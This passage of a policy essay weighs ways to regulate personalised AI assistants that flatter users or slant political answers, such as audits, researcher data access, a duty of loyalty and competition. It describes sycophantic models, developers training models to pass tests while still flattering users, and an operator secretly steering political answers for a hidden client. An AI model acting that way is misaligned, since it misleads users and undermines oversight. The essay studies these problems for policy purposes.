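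Disclosure may also deter some attempts at influence. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. In variant B, a client that expected this reaction might not hire the operator. This deterrent would be weaker in variant A, where no client has a reputation to lose, although the assistant's developer does.

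### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies can reasonably object to publishing everything, because detailed reward weights and raters' instructions could help a competitor copy an assistant that took years to develop. These details could also help outsiders exploit the assistant, for example by writing web pages in the style it tends to favour.

Companies can instead give much of this information to a regulator in confidence. The secrecy argument is also much weaker for the facts most useful to Anna. An operator can name its client, or a company can admit that ratings affect political answers, without revealing how to build a competing model.

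It is harder to stop the company itself from gaming a test. If the law requires a sycophancy score, developers will train models to improve it, but the models may keep flattering users in ways the test doesn't measure. A regulator can use unpublished questions and change them regularly, but then outsiders can't fully check its results.

A company can file a false statement of purpose, and the operator in variant B may well do so, since it already hides its client. For this reason, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that these statements should be binding and open to audit. A false statement would at least make the regulator's case simpler, because the regulator would only have to compare the statement with the contract and the system prompt.

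### What the alternatives would catch

Other measures involve examining the assistant's answers, giving outsiders access to the company's records, or restricting what the company may do. The table shows what each could do about Anna's assistant if it worked as intended.

| Measure | Variant A: adapted to ratings | Variant B: hidden client | Variant C: requested advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests across user profiles | Could find the slant if they reproduce the rating history | Could find the slant but not the client | Would find a slant that Anna requested |
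| Independent audit | Could trace the slant to ratings | Could find the client with access to prompts and contracts | Could confirm her request |
| Researcher data access | Could show the pattern at the largest services | Unlikely to reach a small operator | Could show how many people ask for advocates |
| Switch for personalisation | Removes the slant that comes from her profile | Stops the tailoring but not the client's message | May remove the advocate she wants |
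| Duty of loyalty | Depends on what loyalty requires | Clear breach | Normally no breach |

Standard tests examine a model's answers directly, so testers don't have to predict its behaviour from its training. Kuenzler and Schmid recommend experiments that vary the information a model has about a user's opinions, as well as benchmarks such as GermanPartiesQA, which helps researchers compare models' answers with the positions of political parties. An outside tester could ask the same question about the rent cap under different user profiles and count the arguments on each side.

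One difficulty is that researchers measure sycophancy in very different ways, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* notes. One measure can miss a difference that another finds. In tests by Naveed and Fain, a mildly and a strongly sycophantic version of the same model each validated users about 94% of the time. But when the researchers presented both sides of the same personal conflict separately, the mild version told both people they were not at fault in 41% of cases, and the strong version did so in 63%.

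*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a measure of sycophancy that both people and software can apply to conversations with no correct answer. It scores several aspects of sycophancy separately, which is useful because people tend to like an excited tone but dislike obsequiousness. But a calm, polite answer that left out the case against the rent cap might still score well.

The most serious objection to standard tests is that they can't easily recreate long use. Variant A developed as Anna rated answers over time, so a tester who opens a new account and types in a political opinion gets an assistant that hasn't learned from those ratings. To find the slant, the tester would have to simulate months of feedback or get the company's help to test real profiles.

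**Independent audits** could provide that help. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), a co-founder of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, argues that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 still rely mainly on companies, which choose their own methods and decide what counts as harmful behaviour. Researchers can study a social network partly from outside by collecting what it shows people, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation.

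Belli prefers the approach of EU food law, which defines what is safe and has national authorities take samples. For Anna's assistant, an auditor could inspect the system prompt, rerun real questions without the stored profile, and check who was paying the operator. These checks would distinguish all three variants if the operator handed over its real records.

The comparison with food also shows the main weakness of audits, which is the lack of a standard. An inspector can compare a sample with a legal limit for a contaminant, but no law sets how many counterarguments an answer about rents should contain. An auditor can therefore check whether the company followed its own procedure but not whether the procedure was good enough. Large services also pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act, so an auditor may hesitate to offend a client, although Pornhub has repeatedly received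 a bad rating.

**Researcher access** under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets outsiders investigate questions that a company or its auditor might avoid. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, sets out the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They must also show that they need the data they request, and publish their results free of charge.

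A second route gives access to publicly available data without this vetting, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers at non-profit organisations can use it too. Public data is useful for studying posts on a social network but of little help with private chats. The vetted route is more promising, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

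A legal right to data is also more secure than access that depends on a company's goodwill. Belli recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 while they were studying its political advertising, and that Meta closed its public monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. But enforcing a legal right can be slow. The Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, partly over researchers' access to data, and fined it €120 million two years later. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission did not accept X's plan to comply until July 2026. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises a conference talk that described Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

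Companies may also interpret the right narrowly. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Digital Services Act nor its detailed rules on access define "data", which lets platforms offer aggregated, anonymous datasets of their own design. Aggregation could hide the slants that researchers need to see in variant A, because opposite slants cancel out in an average.

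Privacy is the strongest reason for caution. The most useful records are chats in which people discuss their politics, illnesses and marriages, and even a careful researcher may learn things users never meant to share. Researchers could instead write the test and have the company run it on real profiles under supervision, returning only the counts for each group. This protects users better, but researchers then have to trust the company to run the test properly.

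**A switch that turns personalisation off** is easy to provide and gives Anna some control without an investigation. Its main weakness is that assistants also tend to agree with users they have no profile of, as the default model tested by Naveed and Fain did. In variant B, the operator can still send her the case against the cap that it sends everyone else.

**A duty of loyalty** would require the company to act in the user's interests, as lawyers must for their clients and trustees for their beneficiaries. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed a similar duty for online companies that hold people's data. He called these companies information fiduciaries. The operator in variant B would clearly breach a duty of loyalty by secretly serving someone else. A regulator would not have to show that Anna changed her vote or suffered any harm, so the duty would avoid the main obstacles in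 the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such a duty would conflict with directors' obligations to shareholders, and that a company that makes its money from users' attention could hardly be loyal to them without changing its business. Lawmakers could partly answer this by ranking the duty to users above the one to shareholders. It is harder to say what loyalty means for a personalised assistant, because a loyal lawyer argues the client's side while a loyal doctor gives unwelcome news. In variant A, the one-sidedness of Anna's assistant could be defended by the lawyer's standard but not by the doctor's. A narrower duty not to serve undisclosed third parties would avoid that dispute, but it would not cover variant A.

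### Competition and continuing control of design

Kuenzler and Schmid think these problems begin with companies' incentives. A company that profits from attention does not bear all the harm when its assistant gives people a distorted picture of politics. They argue that EU law concentrates on checks before release and harmful content afterwards, and gives too little attention to how the market rewards particular designs.

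Kuenzler and Schmid want more competition, so that a few models don't supply most people's political information. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on very powerful digital companies known as gatekeepers, could help. It restricts how gatekeepers favour their own services and combine personal data, and sometimes requires them to share data with others. Kuenzler and Schmid propose adding language models to the services the Act explicitly covers. Competing models may lean in different directions, and people could then choose among them.

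The best argument against relying on competition is that customers may choose the assistant that agrees with them. The low ratings for the accuracy-first model in the study by Naveed and Fain support this concern. But neither openly sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default, so competition may preserve the present level of flattery without raising it much. More choice also doesn't guarantee that anyone hears both sides, since supporters and opponents of the rent cap could each pick an assistant known for sharing their politics.

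Kuenzler and Schmid combine competition with what they call self-governance, and they don't claim that competition removes bias. Under self-governance, users would have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers, including after release. Regulators could commission outside audits, act on users' complaints and order design changes. In variant A, for example, a regulator could order the company to stop using ratings to adapt political answers.

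Continuing oversight suits products that change every few weeks much better than a single check before release does. Its greatest danger is political pressure, which Kuenzler and Schmid raise as an objection to regulating content. The power to order design changes would be safer with an independent authority that could make rules only about process, such as rules on hidden clients or the use of ratings.

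### Harm that no single user can show

Most legal remedies apply only when a person has been harmed or a company has broken a specific rule. Kommerskollegium argues that some risks of AI involve neither. Design choices that are individually lawful can have a cumulative effect when millions of people use a product every day. One slightly selective answer about rents may do Anna no significant harm, but similar answers to a whole electorate could change what people know and how far apart their opinions are.

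The board distinguishes effects on the information available to people, on how they interpret it and on what they do. It finds that no EU authority has a clear mandate to deal with their combined long-term result. The Digital Services Act recognises risks to public debate and elections but doesn't set a threshold at which gradual damage requires action. The board compares this with the early regulation of chemicals, when laws dealt with one substance at a time. The EU later adopted a broader system, REACH, to cover repeated exposure to many substances together.

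Kommerskollegium wants regulators to treat behavioural influence as a central risk under the Digital Services Act, with advance assessment and better access to data. It does not propose a new law. Its approach would suit variant A, where the pattern may be visible only when many users are compared. However, the analysis assumes that language models give everyone broadly similar answers, which is no longer safe to assume for assistants with memory. Personalisation strengthens the case for comparing groups, because people who receive different answers can't easily discover the pattern themselves.

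Collective effects can be measured even when nobody can identify the people affected. The board cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users that tested messages encouraging people to vote in the 2010 US congressional elections. By comparing randomly assigned groups, the researchers estimated that one message directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, though they could not say which people these were. The same method could measure the collective effect of assistants that adapt to ratings.

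Regulators would still find it hard to decide which differences count as harm, and Kommerskollegium acknowledges that researchers disagree about the size of effects such as filter bubbles. A regulator that could act on any collective change of opinion would therefore have great power and little evidence to limit how it used that power. Its decisions would be better justified if it also had to show that the assistant had withheld arguments from people without their knowledge.
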